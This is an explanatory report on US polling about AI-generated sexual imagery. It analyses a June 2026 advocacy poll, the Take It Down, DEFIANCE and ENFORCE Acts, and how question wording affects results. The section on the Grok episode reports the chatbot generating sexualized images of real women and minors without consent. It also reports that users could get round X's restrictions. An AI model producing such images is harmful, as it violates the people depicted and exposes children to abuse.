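# US public concern about AI-generated sexual imagery: the June 2026 poll, the DEFIANCE Act and the ENFORCE Act

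## Background: AI sexual imagery, the law in force and the two bills

In August 2026 the American nonprofit Women Who Tech and the American digital agency Rad Campaign published a national poll on public attitudes to artificial intelligence, conducted from June 13 to 18. Their announcement, *New Poll Shows Overwhelming Concerns Over Misuse of AI to Sexualize Women* (2026), reported that 71% of respondents had some or high concern about AI deepfakes that sexualize children, and 67% about AI sexual imagery of women. It also reported that 73% were concerned to some degree about AI spreading disinformation before the November midterm elections. The announcement cited two bills that had passed the Senate and were waiting in the House of Representatives. The DEFIANCE Act would let people shown in sexual deepfakes sue those responsible, and the ENFORCE Act would widen the prosecution of AI-generated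 child sexual abuse material.

### Terms

A sexual deepfake is a realistic image or video, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person nude or in a sexual act. If that person did not agree to it, it counts as nonconsensual intimate imagery, a category that also includes real pictures, such as a private photograph a former partner posts online. American bills and statutes use the term "digital forgery" for a fabricated or altered intimate image of an identifiable person. Child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, means images or video of the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. Many US statutes still use the older term "child pornography."

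The law treats adults and children differently mainly because of consent. An adult may lawfully pose for sexual images and share or sell them, and the First Amendment protects much of that material. A law about adults therefore has to single out images made or spread without the consent of the person shown. A child cannot give valid consent, so producing, distributing or possessing CSAM is a crime whatever anyone agreed to.

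AI has complicated the second half of this scheme, since a realistic image of abuse may now show a child who does not exist. Thorn, a nonprofit that works against the sexual exploitation of children, explains the current law in *The ENFORCE Act* (2025). If an image depicts a real child, prosecutors use the CSAM statutes, whether or not someone altered it with AI. If AI generated the whole image and it depicts no real child, they use federal obscenity law. The consequences of a conviction can differ considerably between the two. AI-generated CSAM is thus already illegal in the United States. The poll announcement described the ENFORCE Act as a bill that would let prosecutors charge such material "like any other," which could suggest that they cannot charge it now.

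### The Grok episode

Much of the 2026 debate stems from events on X, Elon Musk's social network, over a few weeks. Musk's AI company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, makes the chatbot Grok, which replies publicly to users' requests on X. In late December 2025, many users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women, without the women's permission, to show them in bikinis, transparent clothing or sexualized poses. Some of the people in the pictures were minors. One researcher counted thousands of images an hour, as The Decoder reported in *After Grok's deepfake flood, Senate passes bill*.

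Some of this output does not fit the definition of a sexual deepfake given above. A fake picture of a real woman in a bikini may be degrading, but it does not show her nude or in a sexual act, and federal law on intimate images generally applies only to nudity or sexually explicit conduct. "Sexualized image" is therefore a safer term for the Grok material as a whole.

X restricted the feature in stages. Around January 9, 2026, it limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. The office of Keir Starmer, then British prime minister, objected that X had merely turned the making of unlawful images into a "premium service." In mid-January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, and that it would block such images in places where they are illegal. Thubron (2026), in *X blocks Grok from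 generating revealing images of real people*, noted reports that users could still get around the restriction. Musk wrote that he was not aware of any naked underage images from Grok, "literally zero." In March three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI, alleging that a user had used Grok to turn pictures of them into child sexual abuse images.

Governments quickly opened inquiries. California's attorney general began an investigation, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for some weeks. On January 26, the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced that it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of putting Grok on its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The British media regulator Ofcom also opened a case in January and was still considering in October whether X had met its legal duties.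 CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* cites an earlier Reuters finding that Grok still produced sexualized images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act on January 13, at the height of the Grok scandal. The bill's sponsors had introduced it the previous May, before the scandal began, but Roll Call's *Senate passes bill targeting nonconsensual deepfake images* reported that on the Senate floor its lead sponsor, Senator Richard Durbin of Illinois, cited X's conduct as the reason to pass it.

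### The Take It Down Act

The United States already had a federal law against publishing sexual deepfakes when the Grok images appeared. Before that law, victims relied mostly on state laws. Engadget's *US Congress passes 'Take It Down' revenge porn bill* reported that 20 states had laws covering deepfakes in spring 2025, while nearly every state had some law on real intimate images. In 2022, Congress had also created a federal right to sue over intimate images, but the statute doesn't mention fabricated ones, and whether it covers them remains unsettled.

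The Take It Down Act passed the Senate in February 2025 and the House in April, by 409 votes to 2. President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025. It created a set of crimes, which took effect immediately, and a removal duty for online platforms, which began a year later.

In the criminal part of the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the U.S. Congress made it an offense to knowingly publish, through an online service, either a real intimate image or a digital forgery of an identifiable person. A forgery counts only if a reasonable person, looking at it as a whole, could not tell it from an authentic picture. That leaves out cartoons and crude composites. When the forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must prove

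- that the person shown did not consent to publication;
- that the person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting;
- that the image is not a matter of public concern;
- that the publisher meant to cause harm, or that the publication did cause psychological, financial or reputational harm.

For a real image of an adult, a privacy test replaces the first of these. The test is whether the publisher knew, or should have known, that the person in the image could reasonably expect it to stay private when someone made or obtained it. A person who agrees to the creation of an image, or sends it to one other person, has not thereby agreed to its publication.

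For the offenses concerning minors, prosecutors must show that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. Consent and public concern are not part of this test. It is in one respect harder to meet than the test for adults, because harm without such an intent is not enough. The Act also excludes child pornography and obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, which other federal statutes already cover, so its child offenses matter mainly for images that fall outside those definitions.

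Threats to publish are crimes too, if the purpose is to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause distress. The maximum prison terms are as follows.

| Offense | Adult shown | Minor shown |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real intimate image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Publishing a digital forgery | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real intimate image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a digital forgery | 18 months | 30 months |

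Courts must also order restitution to victims of the publication offenses and forfeiture of the proceeds. The Act makes exceptions for good-faith reports to the police, medical and educational uses, and people who publish images of themselves. None of the offenses covers someone who makes a sexual deepfake of an adult and keeps it without threatening to publish it. The Act also does not define "publish". The Congressional Research Service, Congress's research office, warned in its report *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) that a court might not count sending an image to one person by email or direct message as publishing it.

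The second part of the Act concerns platforms. Since May 19, 2026, public websites and apps that mainly host material from their users, and sites that make a business of nonconsensual intimate imagery, have had to run a process through which people can request the removal of intimate images of themselves. The duty does not cover internet access providers, email or most sites that choose their own content. A valid request must be in writing and signed, and must include contact details, enough information to find the image and a short statement that the person believes in good faith that it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to take the image down and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the duty, including against nonprofit organizations, which it does not normally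 oversee. The poll's fieldwork began less than four weeks after the duty took effect, too soon for respondents to have had much experience of it.

The Act's text does not make clear whether the removal duty covers deepfakes. The criminal part names "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries" separately, while the removal part mentions only the former. The Congressional Research Service noted that a court could conclude that Congress left forgeries out on purpose. But the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, so it is more natural to read the removal duty as covering forgeries too. The National Law Review (2026) likewise described the law as aimed at both real images and AI deepfakes.

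Critics of the removal duty worried instead that it would reach too far. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that 48 hours is too short to check a request and that platforms would delete whatever anyone reported. The Act gives platforms some reason to do so, because they risk a penalty for leaving up an unlawful image but are immune from liability for removing a lawful one in good faith. The Act gives the person who posted a lawful image no way to appeal its removal.

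### The two bills and their path through Congress

The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, in the version before the U.S. Congress, would let a person shown in a sexual deepfake bring a civil suit against anyone who knowingly makes, shares, or solicits and receives it without that person's consent, or who holds it intending to share it. A successful plaintiff could claim liquidated damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct is connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. These amounts are fixed in the bill and require no proof of loss.

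The *ENFORCE Act*, also before the U.S. Congress, would make clear that producing an AI-altered sexual image of a real child is a crime even if the maker never meant to distribute it. It would also extend several consequences of a CSAM conviction, including sex-offender registration, to offenses involving obscene images of child sexual abuse. In Office of Senator John Cornyn's *Cornyn, Blumenthal, Lee, Kennedy Bill to Prosecute AI-Generated CSAM Passes Senate Unanimously* (2025), its sponsors presented the bill as a way to give offenders who use AI the same statutory penalties as those who create or distribute other CSAM.

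Both bills passed the Senate by unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. The Congressional Record covers the ENFORCE Act's passage in a few lines. The clerk read the title, nobody objected to taking the bill out of committee, and the presiding officer declared it passed "without objection." Unanimous consent is weaker evidence of support than a hundred votes in favor, though it does suggest that no senator opposed either bill strongly enough to block it.

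A bill the Senate has passed becomes law only if the House passes the same text and the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto. The House does not have to take up the bill. Its leaders can refer it to a committee, bring it to the floor or leave it "held at the desk," meaning the House has received it but has neither sent it to a committee nor voted on it. The ENFORCE Act has been held at the desk since December 17, 2025, according to The Lobby News' *ENFORCE Act* page. The House received the DEFIANCE Act on the day the Senate passed it, according to The Lobby News' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* page. A House version of the DEFIANCE Act went to the Judiciary Committee in 2025, but that referral did not advance the Senate's bill.

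Bills that have not passed both chambers lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, and the current one, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027. After that date, sponsors would have to reintroduce both bills, and the Senate would have to pass them again. The DEFIANCE Act has already lapsed once. The Senate passed an earlier version in July 2024, but the House never voted on it, and the sponsors reintroduced the bill in May 2025, according to RiverBender's *Durbin, Graham, Reps. Ocasio-Cortez & Lee Introduce Bipartisan Legislation*.

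### Timeline

- July 2024: The Senate passes the first version of the DEFIANCE Act. It lapses in January 2025 without a House vote.
- May 19, 2025: President Trump signs the Take It Down Act, and its criminal provisions take effect.
- May 21, 2025: Sponsors reintroduce the DEFIANCE Act in both chambers.
- August 1, 2025: Sponsors introduce the ENFORCE Act in the House. The Senate version follows on October 21.
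- December 16, 2025: The Senate passes the ENFORCE Act.
- Late December 2025 to mid-January 2026: Users of X obtain sexualized images of real women and minors from Grok, and X restricts the feature.
- January 13, 2026: The Senate passes the DEFIANCE Act for the second time.
- May 19, 2026: The platform removal duty in the Take It Down Act takes effect.
- June 13–18, 2026: Fieldwork for the Women Who Tech and Rad Campaign poll. The groups publish the results in August.
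- November 17, 2026: The media personality Paris Hilton, who has spoken publicly about sexual deepfakes of herself, joins two of the DEFIANCE Act's House sponsors at the Capitol to ask for a vote, as reported in CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*.
- December 2, 2026: The DEFIANCE Act is still held at the desk, according to the bill tracker Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* page.

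## What the June 2026 poll asked and found

Allyson Kapin founded both organizations behind the poll, Women Who Tech and Rad Campaign, so the two sponsors are not independent of each other. Futurum Group's *State of Women in Tech and Startups Report* describes Women Who Tech as a nonprofit that supports women technology entrepreneurs and works to close their funding gap, and Rad Campaign as Kapin's agency for fundraising and grassroots movements. Kapin used the poll's announcement to call for legislation.

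Rad Campaign has used polls this way before, publishing at least two surveys on online harassment with Craigslist founder Craig Newmark and the polling firm Lincoln Park Strategies. The earlier one found that harassment had affected 25% of Americans, according to Rad Campaign's *New Poll Details Widespread Harassment Online, Especially on Facebook*. Mic's *Online Harassment Thrives in 2016* (2016) reported that the later one surveyed 1,017 adults and found that 22% had experienced harassment or knew a victim. In Rad Campaign's *New survey on online harassment reveals that efforts by social media networks* (2016), Kapin concluded that the problem was "not going away," which was reasonable given how small the change was, and asked social networks for better reporting tools and faster responses.

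### What the sponsors disclosed

Women Who Tech and Rad Campaign did not name a pollster in their announcement of the 2026 poll, or give the sample size, recruitment method, weighting, margin of sampling error or question wording. For the 2016 poll, readers could find out which firm had worked on it and how many people had answered. The 2026 announcement referred readers to a separate page for the full results and methodology, but searches in December 2026 did not find that page, so the announcement is the only source for the figures below.

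PBS's *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* explains that pollsters often release results with little information about the method, the questions or who was behind the survey. It adds that the Associated Press checks a poll's transparency and rigor before writing about it. This announcement alone does not contain enough information to complete such a check.

Other organizations, including the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (*AI Toplines*, 2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), polled Americans about AI in the same weeks and published much more.

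| | Women Who Tech and Rad Campaign | AIPI | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork, 2026 | June 13–18 | June 10–11 | June 16–July 19 |
| Population | Unclear | Likely voters | US adults |
| Sample size | Not stated | 1,007 | 1,320 |
| Recruitment | Not stated | Web panels | Panel |
| Weighting | Not stated | Gender, race, education, age, 2024 presidential vote, attention checks | Age, sex, race or ethnicity, education, region and other benchmarks |
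| Margin of error | Not stated | ±4.2 points | ±3.48 points |

The population polled is unclear because the announcement refers in different places to "Americans," "voters" and "respondents." The announcement also compares registered voters with unregistered people, so the sample cannot have consisted of voters alone.

### The results

Women Who Tech and Rad Campaign published the following figures, apart from those on individual platforms.

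| Subject | Answer or group | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI deepfakes that sexualize children | Some or high concern | 71% |
| AI used to create sexual imagery of women | Some or high concern | 67% |
| AI spreading disinformation before the midterms | Some level of concern | 73% |
| AI spreading disinformation before the midterms | "Very concerned" | 49% |
| Politicians' use of AI-generated content | Require disclosure | 42% |
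| Politicians' use of AI-generated content | Prohibit it on official government accounts | 39% |
| Politicians' use of AI-generated content | No restriction | 19% |
| Concern about AI misuse in politics | College-educated | 50% |
| Concern about AI misuse in politics | Not college-educated | 41% |
| Concern about AI misuse in politics | Registered to vote | 47% |
| Concern about AI misuse in politics | Not registered | 35% |

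The last four rows are hard to interpret. They can't be a breakdown of the 49% who were "very concerned" about election disinformation, although they look like one. Every respondent is either registered or not, so the figure for the whole sample must be between 35% and 47%. The education figures also place it between 41% and 50%. If both pairs come from one question, the overall result was between 41% and 47%, and the announcement contains no concern figure in that range. The four percentages must belong to some other question, or to one level of answer on it.

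The figures on platforms concern misinformation and disinformation, and the base for each is the people who use that platform.

| Platform | "More" or "a lot more" common | Same amount or more | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 51% | 88% | 12% |
| Instagram | 48% | 93% | 7% |
| TikTok | 48% | 87% | 13% |
| Facebook | 47% | 91% | 9% |
| YouTube | Not published | 90% | 10% |

The third column looks more dramatic than the second because it includes users who noticed no change. A user who saw little political misinformation a few years ago and sees little now counts toward Instagram's 93%. If both columns come from the same question, about 45% of Instagram users and 37% of X users saw no change. All these figures reflect users' impressions, and users may have become better at spotting false material or quicker to call something false. The question measured only how common users think misinformation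 has become, although the sponsors presented the results as showing that Americans think Big Tech has done too little about it.

The announcement also mentions questions on optimism about AI, how often people use it, and its effects on jobs, companies and the economy, but gives no results for them. The order of the questions is unclear, which matters because several questions in a row about AI's harms could make respondents worried before they reach the next one.

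### Sampling error

A poll that picks people at random will usually miss the true figure by a little, simply because of who happened to be picked. The margin of sampling error is the range around a poll figure that reflects this chance. Pollsters normally set it so that, if they repeated the poll many times, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true figure. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin is

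1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

The square root gives the typical size of the error due to chance. On a bell curve, 95% of cases fall within 1.96 times that size on either side of the center.

The poll's sample size is unknown, but 1,000 is common for a national survey. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error at 95% confidence for the 71% concerned about deepfakes that sexualize children would be 1.96 × √(0.71 × 0.29 / 1,000), or about 2.8 percentage points, giving a range of about 68% to 74%. For the 67% concerned about sexual imagery of women, the margin would be 2.9 points. The margin on the 71% would be about 4 points with 500 respondents and 2 points with 2,000, because halving the margin requires four times as many respondents.

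This simple formula usually understates a real poll's margin of error, because it applies only when all respondents count equally. Pollsters weight their samples, counting each person from an underrepresented group as more than one person and each person from an overrepresented group as less than one. Weighting makes the sample resemble the population, but the result then depends more on the answers of a few heavily weighted people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reported a "design effect" of 1.67 for its survey, which means that weighting and other features of the design multiplied the variance of the results by 1.67. Its 1,320 respondents therefore gave about the same precision as a simple random sample of 790, and the margin grew from 2.7 points to about 3.5. The same design effect would raise the 2.8-point margin in the example above to 3.6 points.

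Not every published margin includes such an allowance. AIPI reported a margin of 4.2 points for 1,007 people, where the simple formula gives at most 3.1. Scripps News' *40% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (2026) reported 2.2 points for 1,000 people, which is smaller than the simple formula gives for a result near 50%. Even if Women Who Tech and Rad Campaign had published a margin, readers would have needed to know how they calculated it.

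Sampling error is larger for subgroups than for a full sample, as Fox News notes about its own poll of 1,001 registered voters. If 400 of 1,000 respondents in the June poll were college-educated and 600 were not, the margin of error on the nine-point gap between them would be 6.3 points, or about 8 with Annenberg's design effect. If 800 were registered to vote and 200 were not, the margin on the 12-point gap between those groups would be 7.5 points, or just under 10 with the design effect. On those assumptions, both gaps are probably real. If the sample were only 500, the education gap could be due to chance.

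### Opt-in panels

The formula also depends on random selection, which many online polls do not use. They survey opt-in panels, made up of people who volunteered to take online surveys, often for small rewards. Other pollsters pick people at random and invite them to join a panel. *The State of Online Harassment* describes one such panel, Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. Pew gives members without home internet a tablet and a connection so that the results include people who are rarely online. In a September 2020 survey, 10,093 of the 11,506 members Pew sampled responded.

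In an opt-in panel, nobody knows how likely a given American was to be asked. Volunteers may differ from other people in ways that affect their answers. If people who join survey panels spend more time on social media, for example, they are more likely to have come across the Grok images, and more of them may be worried. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

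Weighting can correct only for traits the pollster measures. The published figures by education were 50% for college-educated people and 41% for others. If 60% of a sample were college-educated, the overall result would be 46.4%. If they made up 40% of the population, weighting would lower the result to 44.6%. But if college-educated people on the panel worry more than other college-educated people do, the 50% is too high, and weighting by education won't correct it.

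Some answers may come from inattentive people or from bots. Pew Research Center has warned that online opt-in polls can mislead, especially about young people and Hispanic adults, and that AI can be used to fake survey responses at scale. As a partial defense, AIPI considered whether respondents had passed attention checks when it weighted the results.

It is not known whether the June poll used an opt-in panel. If it did, the margin of plus or minus 2.8 points covers only part of the possible error, and no formula can calculate the rest. Even so, the finding of a majority is unlikely to be wrong. The 67% would have to be 17 points too high before concern about sexual imagery of women became a minority view, which is almost six times the margin for 1,000 respondents. Chance alone could not produce an error that large, though a badly skewed sample could. It is fair to report the result as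 "about two thirds", but a comparison that depends on a difference of two or three points is unreliable.

### What "some or high concern" covers

The 71% and 67% each combine at least two levels of concern, so a person who felt mildly uneasy counts as much as one who thinks the problem urgent. For election disinformation, the sponsors also published the top level separately. 73% had some level of concern and 49% were "very concerned," so roughly a third of the concerned group chose a milder answer. The sponsors published no such split for the two questions on sexual imagery, so those figures show that concern is widespread but not how strong it is. The proportions for disinformation may not apply, because sexual abuse of children may provoke stronger feelings.

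The announcement does not show how the remaining 29% and 33% answered. They may have chosen low concern or none, or said they weren't sure. Few of them are likely to approve of such images. In April 2026, 92% of respondents in YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) said AI tools should not be allowed to generate sexually explicit content of children, and 2% said they should. People can want something banned and still report little concern about it, perhaps because they think it is rare, have never heard of it or assume the police are dealing with it.

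The treatment of undecided people is also unclear for the question on politicians. Its three answers, 42%, 39% and 19%, add up to 100%. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), a June survey on a related subject, recorded 4.8% as unsure whether campaigns should disclose their use of AI. In the Women Who Tech and Rad Campaign poll, either respondents could not choose "not sure" or the sponsors left those who did out of the percentages. Leaving them out raises every other figure. If a tenth of the sample had been unsure and been left out, the 42% for disclosure would be about 38% of everyone asked.

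The published wording also leaves unclear what respondents had in mind. The item on women refers to AI "being used to create sexual imagery of women," without mentioning consent or real, identifiable women. Some respondents may have been thinking of sexual deepfakes, and others of AI pornography that shows nobody real, or of a coarsening culture in general. The item on children refers to deepfakes that "sexualize" them, which could cover a fake swimsuit picture as well as material that meets the legal definition of CSAM. The actual questions may have been more exact, but without them, the 67% can't be taken as a measure of concern about sexual deepfakes specifically.

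### The announcement's claims

The announcement's headline calls the concerns "overwhelming." The word has no fixed threshold in polling, but other organizations have tended to use it for larger majorities. Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* applies it to majorities of 74% and 80%, and Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025) to one of 84%. "Large majority" would fit both the 71% and the 67% who expressed concern in this poll. "Overwhelming concern" may also suggest that people feel strongly, which the combined figures cannot show.

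Women Who Tech and Rad Campaign called the sexualization of women and children "one of the strongest areas of concern." That is accurate, though the highest figure they published was 73%, for election disinformation. The 71% for sexualization is too close to that to rank the two subjects, and the answer scales may have differed. The two groups also called the poll the first to quantify concern about AI sexual imagery of women, although AIPI's *Poll* had asked voters in January 2024 about banning nonconsensual AI pornography, and Williams (2024), in *Poll*, covered a survey on who should be held responsible for sexual deepfakes.

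The sponsors' claim that Americans "widely reject the use of AI in elections, politics, and government" is less defensible. On the question about politicians, 42% chose disclosure, which permits politicians to use AI-generated content if they label it, and 19% wanted no restriction, so 61% chose an answer that allows its use. The other 39% favored prohibiting it on official government accounts, not in politics as a whole. In total, 81% wanted some rule on politicians' use of such content. The three options were also not mutually exclusive, since a person could want both labels on campaign material and a ban on AI-generated content on official accounts.

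Kapin also said that a "clear bipartisan majority" wanted "safeguards" against sexual deepfakes, as well as limits on how politicians use AI. The announcement gives no figures by party, and the 71% total doesn't prove her claim. In a sample with equal numbers of each group, it could come from 90% of Democrats, 75% of independents and 48% of Republicans. Such a gap seems unlikely, and Kapin is probably right about the parties, given the results of other polls. In the Scripps News survey, 77% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted rules for AI in politics, and the Program for Public Consultation found that 78% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans favored banning deepfakes from campaign advertisements.

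The word "safeguards" is also a problem because the published questions on sexual imagery measured concern, and the only published question about rules dealt with politicians. Someone may be very concerned about sexual deepfakes and still doubt that a new law would help, or think that existing laws are enough. None of the published results mentions the DEFIANCE Act or the ENFORCE Act, or describes what either would do. The sponsors mentioned the two bills as background. The published results therefore do not show that 67% of Americans support the DEFIANCE Act or that 71% support the ENFORCE Act.

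### The sponsors' case

Kapin said the results showed that policymakers and technology companies are "lagging far behind their own constituents and customers." She said voters may disagree about whether AI will benefit them personally but agree on protection from its abuses, and that victims "have waited long enough." Women Who Tech and Rad Campaign said that federal efforts had had limited effect so far, and that states had been left to act while the White House tried to stop them from regulating AI. They acknowledged that it was too early to judge the Take It Down Act.

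Much of this argument does not depend on the poll. Whether victims have an adequate remedy depends on the law and the courts, and would not change if 40% of the public were concerned. The poll is relevant to whether legislators who vote for new protections need to fear that their constituents do not care about the problem. On that point the result helps the sponsors, since the majority is large enough that a better-documented survey would probably also find one. The result does not show how voters would weigh a right to sue against the objections to it, or whether sexual deepfakes would affect anybody's vote.

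The sponsors' advocacy can affect which questions they ask, which results they publish and how they word the headline, though it does not make the numbers false. A full questionnaire with complete results would let readers judge those choices.

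## Other surveys on AI sexual imagery, and how wording changes the answers

Women Who Tech and Rad Campaign published figures on how concerned people were about AI sexual imagery, but none on what respondents wanted done about it. Since 2024, other pollsters have asked about banning it, requiring its removal and imposing legal liability. Nearly all found majority support, ranging from 56% to 99%. Question wording probably explains much of that range.

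### The 2024 wording experiment

The best evidence on wording comes from a survey that YouGov ran for the news site Tech Policy Press on September 11–13, 2024, eight months before the Take It Down Act became law. YouGov asked 1,136 registered voters whether social media platforms should have to remove sexual images immediately after someone reports them. The question called the images "nonconsensual AI-generated intimate imagery" for some respondents and "sexually explicit digital forgeries" for others. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a group that campaigns against image-based abuse, recommends the second term. Williams reported the following answers.

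| Should platforms have to remove it? | "Nonconsensual AI-generated intimate imagery" | "Sexually explicit digital forgeries" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 77% | 87% |
| Not sure | 19% | 9% |
| No | 5% | Under 5% |

The 10-point gap in "yes" answers is too large to attribute to chance. Williams did not report how many people saw each version, but an even split would have put 568 in each group. The margin of error on the difference would then be 1.96 × √(0.77 × 0.23 / 568 + 0.87 × 0.13 / 568), or about 4.4 points. Weighting would widen it, to 5.7 points if the design effect matched the one Annenberg reported for its own survey.

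Almost all the movement was between "yes" and "not sure." Among people who gave a definite answer, about 94% favored removal under one wording and 95% under the other, so the change of terms seems to have helped unsure people decide without winning over many opponents. "Nonconsensual AI-generated intimate imagery" is hard to grasp quickly, because the reader has to work out whose consent is missing and whether a generated image shows anyone real. "Forgery" is simpler, but it sounds like a crime, which may push people toward "yes." YouGov changed the whole phrase, so the experiment can't separate these effects.

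Voters were much less sure about criminal penalties. Only 56% said that people who "create or share" nonconsensual AI-generated intimate imagery should face them, while 15% said no and nearly a third didn't know. The harder phrase may explain some of the uncertainty. But even among those with an opinion, 79% supported penalties, compared with 94% who supported removal when asked with the same phrase, so some voters who wanted the images taken down did not want anyone prosecuted. The question also combined creating with sharing, which left no good answer for people who wanted to punish those who publish such images but not those who make them and keep them private.

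Sixty-one percent strongly agreed and another 25% somewhat agreed that platforms should be legally accountable for failing to remove digital forgeries after notice. Williams concluded that Americans largely supported the federal bills then in Congress, including the Take It Down Act and the DEFIANCE Act. The answers on removal support the main idea of the Take It Down Act, but none of the published questions covered whether a victim should be able to sue the person who made an image, which is the purpose of the DEFIANCE Act.

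### Support for a ban

Two other surveys in 2024 found far more support for making sexual deepfakes illegal. In January, AIPI found that 84% of 975 voters favored a law against nonconsensual deepfake pornography, and 91% thought the individuals who create it should be legally liable. In February, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland found that 86% of 3,610 registered voters would prohibit the public distribution of pornographic deepfakes made without the consent of the person shown.

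Several things could explain the large gap between these results and the 56% for criminal penalties. "Illegal" and "liable" can mean a fine or a lawsuit, whereas "criminal penalties" suggests prison. "Pornographic" is blunter than "intimate." The Maryland question covered only publicly distributed images, so respondents did not have to decide about private ones. AIPI also polled while sexual deepfakes of a famous singer were in the news, and 84% of its respondents said those images had increased their concern about AI. The surveys differ in too many ways to tell how much each factor mattered.

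The Maryland result is the more informative of the two because its method can show whether support survives a good objection, which a one-line question can't. Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a "policymaking simulation" in which respondents read a briefing, rated strong arguments for and against each proposal, and only then made a recommendation. Experts on both sides of the debate reviewed the text. However, the method measures what voters think after reading material most voters haven't seen, and the sample came from opt-in panels.

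The Program for Public Consultation listed the DEFIANCE Act among the bills that contained this proposal. That description is loose, because respondents judged a general prohibition, not a right to sue. The 86% support is good evidence that voters want legal consequences for sexual deepfakes, but weaker evidence that they want victims to be able to sue.

### YouGov's 2026 surveys

YouGov asked Americans twice in 2026 what "publicly available AI tools" should be allowed to do, and named no advocacy group as sponsor. *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) covered 1,133 adult citizens on January 8–10, during the Grok scandal, and YouGov repeated the questions with 1,082 adult citizens on April 1–5. Both samples came from YouGov's opt-in panel. The table shows the share who said AI tools should not be allowed to generate each kind of material.

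| Material | January | April |
|---|---|---|
| "Undressed" images of real adults, such as in underwear or bikinis, without nudity | 80% | 76% |
| Sexually explicit content of real adults without their consent | 89% | 88% |
| "Undressed" images of children, without nudity | 90% | 90% |
| Sexually explicit content of children | 92% | 92% |

In April, each respondent saw a random 10 of the 15 items on YouGov's list, so about 720 people answered each one. Allowing for weighting, the margin of error for the change between the two surveys is about 5 points on the item about "undressed" adults, so the fall from 80% to 76% may be chance. The other results hardly changed. Opposition therefore does not seem to have depended on Grok being in the news.

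Opposition to images of children was almost the same whether or not the image was explicit. For adults, opposition was 9 to 12 points higher for explicit content, but only the explicit item mentioned consent. The item without nudity is closer to the bikini pictures that Grok users requested, and about three quarters or more of Americans opposed that content too. Someone could oppose it, though, and still expect AI companies to enforce the limit themselves, without a new law.

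British surveys have found more opposition to AI sexual imagery than concern about it. In January 2026, YouGov's *AI tools should not be allowed to make undressed images say Britons* reported that 87% of Britons said AI companies should not be allowed to generate "undressed" images of adults, and 96% said the same about children. Two months earlier, CARE's *One in four unconcerned about non consensual sexual deepfakes* (2025) covered research by the consultancy Crest Advisory, which found that a quarter of people were not concerned about sexual deepfakes made without consent. Callyane Desroches, who wrote the Crest report, pointed to a group of young men who watch pornography, hold misogynistic views and see no harm in such images. The Grok scandal broke between the two surveys and may have changed some minds, but there is a similar gap in the American figures. In the June 2026 poll, 67%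 were concerned about sexual imagery of women, while in April 88% opposed explicit content without consent.

An open-ended question produced an even lower figure. In May 2026 the polling firm Slingshot Strategies told respondents that Grok had created and shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women and more than 23,000 of children, and asked how they felt about it. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), outrage and disgust made up the largest group of answers, at 34%, and 13% had not heard about the incident. The question was hardly neutral, since it opened with alarming numbers. But respondents answered in their own words, which the firm then sorted into categories, so many people who would have ticked "very concerned" on a list probably wrote something that the firm put in another group.

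### Surveys by advocacy groups

The highest figures in 2026 came from organizations campaigning for legislation. International Justice Mission, a nonprofit that works with local authorities against slavery and violence, commissioned Breakthrough Campaigns to survey 1,111 adults online in March. In its release on GlobeNewswire (2026), the group reported that 99% wanted elected officials to prioritize laws that would effectively address online child sexual exploitation, and that 91% supported the STOP CSAM Act, a bill on the duties of online platforms and the rights of survivors.

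The release does not include the questions, so readers can't see how Breakthrough Campaigns described the bill. Few respondents are likely to have known about the bill beforehand, and its name alone is persuasive. The survey also covered online exploitation in general, not AI-generated images specifically. The stated margin of error, 2.94 points, is what the formula for a simple random sample gives for 1,111 people, so it doesn't account for weighting. The group published the results on the day it began bringing more than 250 advocates to Washington to lobby for the bill.

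The Oklahoma Institute for Child Advocacy and the pollster Amber Integrated asked directly about AI in a March 6–8 survey of 603 likely Republican primary voters in Oklahoma. According to The Seminole Producer's *New Polling Data is Clear*, 93% were concerned about AI-generated sexually explicit images involving minors, including 81% who were "very concerned." The survey also found that 91% supported letting state attorneys general and individuals take action against companies that knowingly allow their tools to be used for such images, including 81% who strongly supported it.

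The 93% is 22 points above the June poll's figure for deepfakes that sexualize children. But the Oklahoma sample was narrow, and primary voters follow politics more closely than most people. The Oklahoma question also specified "sexually explicit" images, while "sexualize" can cover milder material. Because of these differences, the comparison doesn't show that Oklahoma Republicans care more about the problem than other Americans do.

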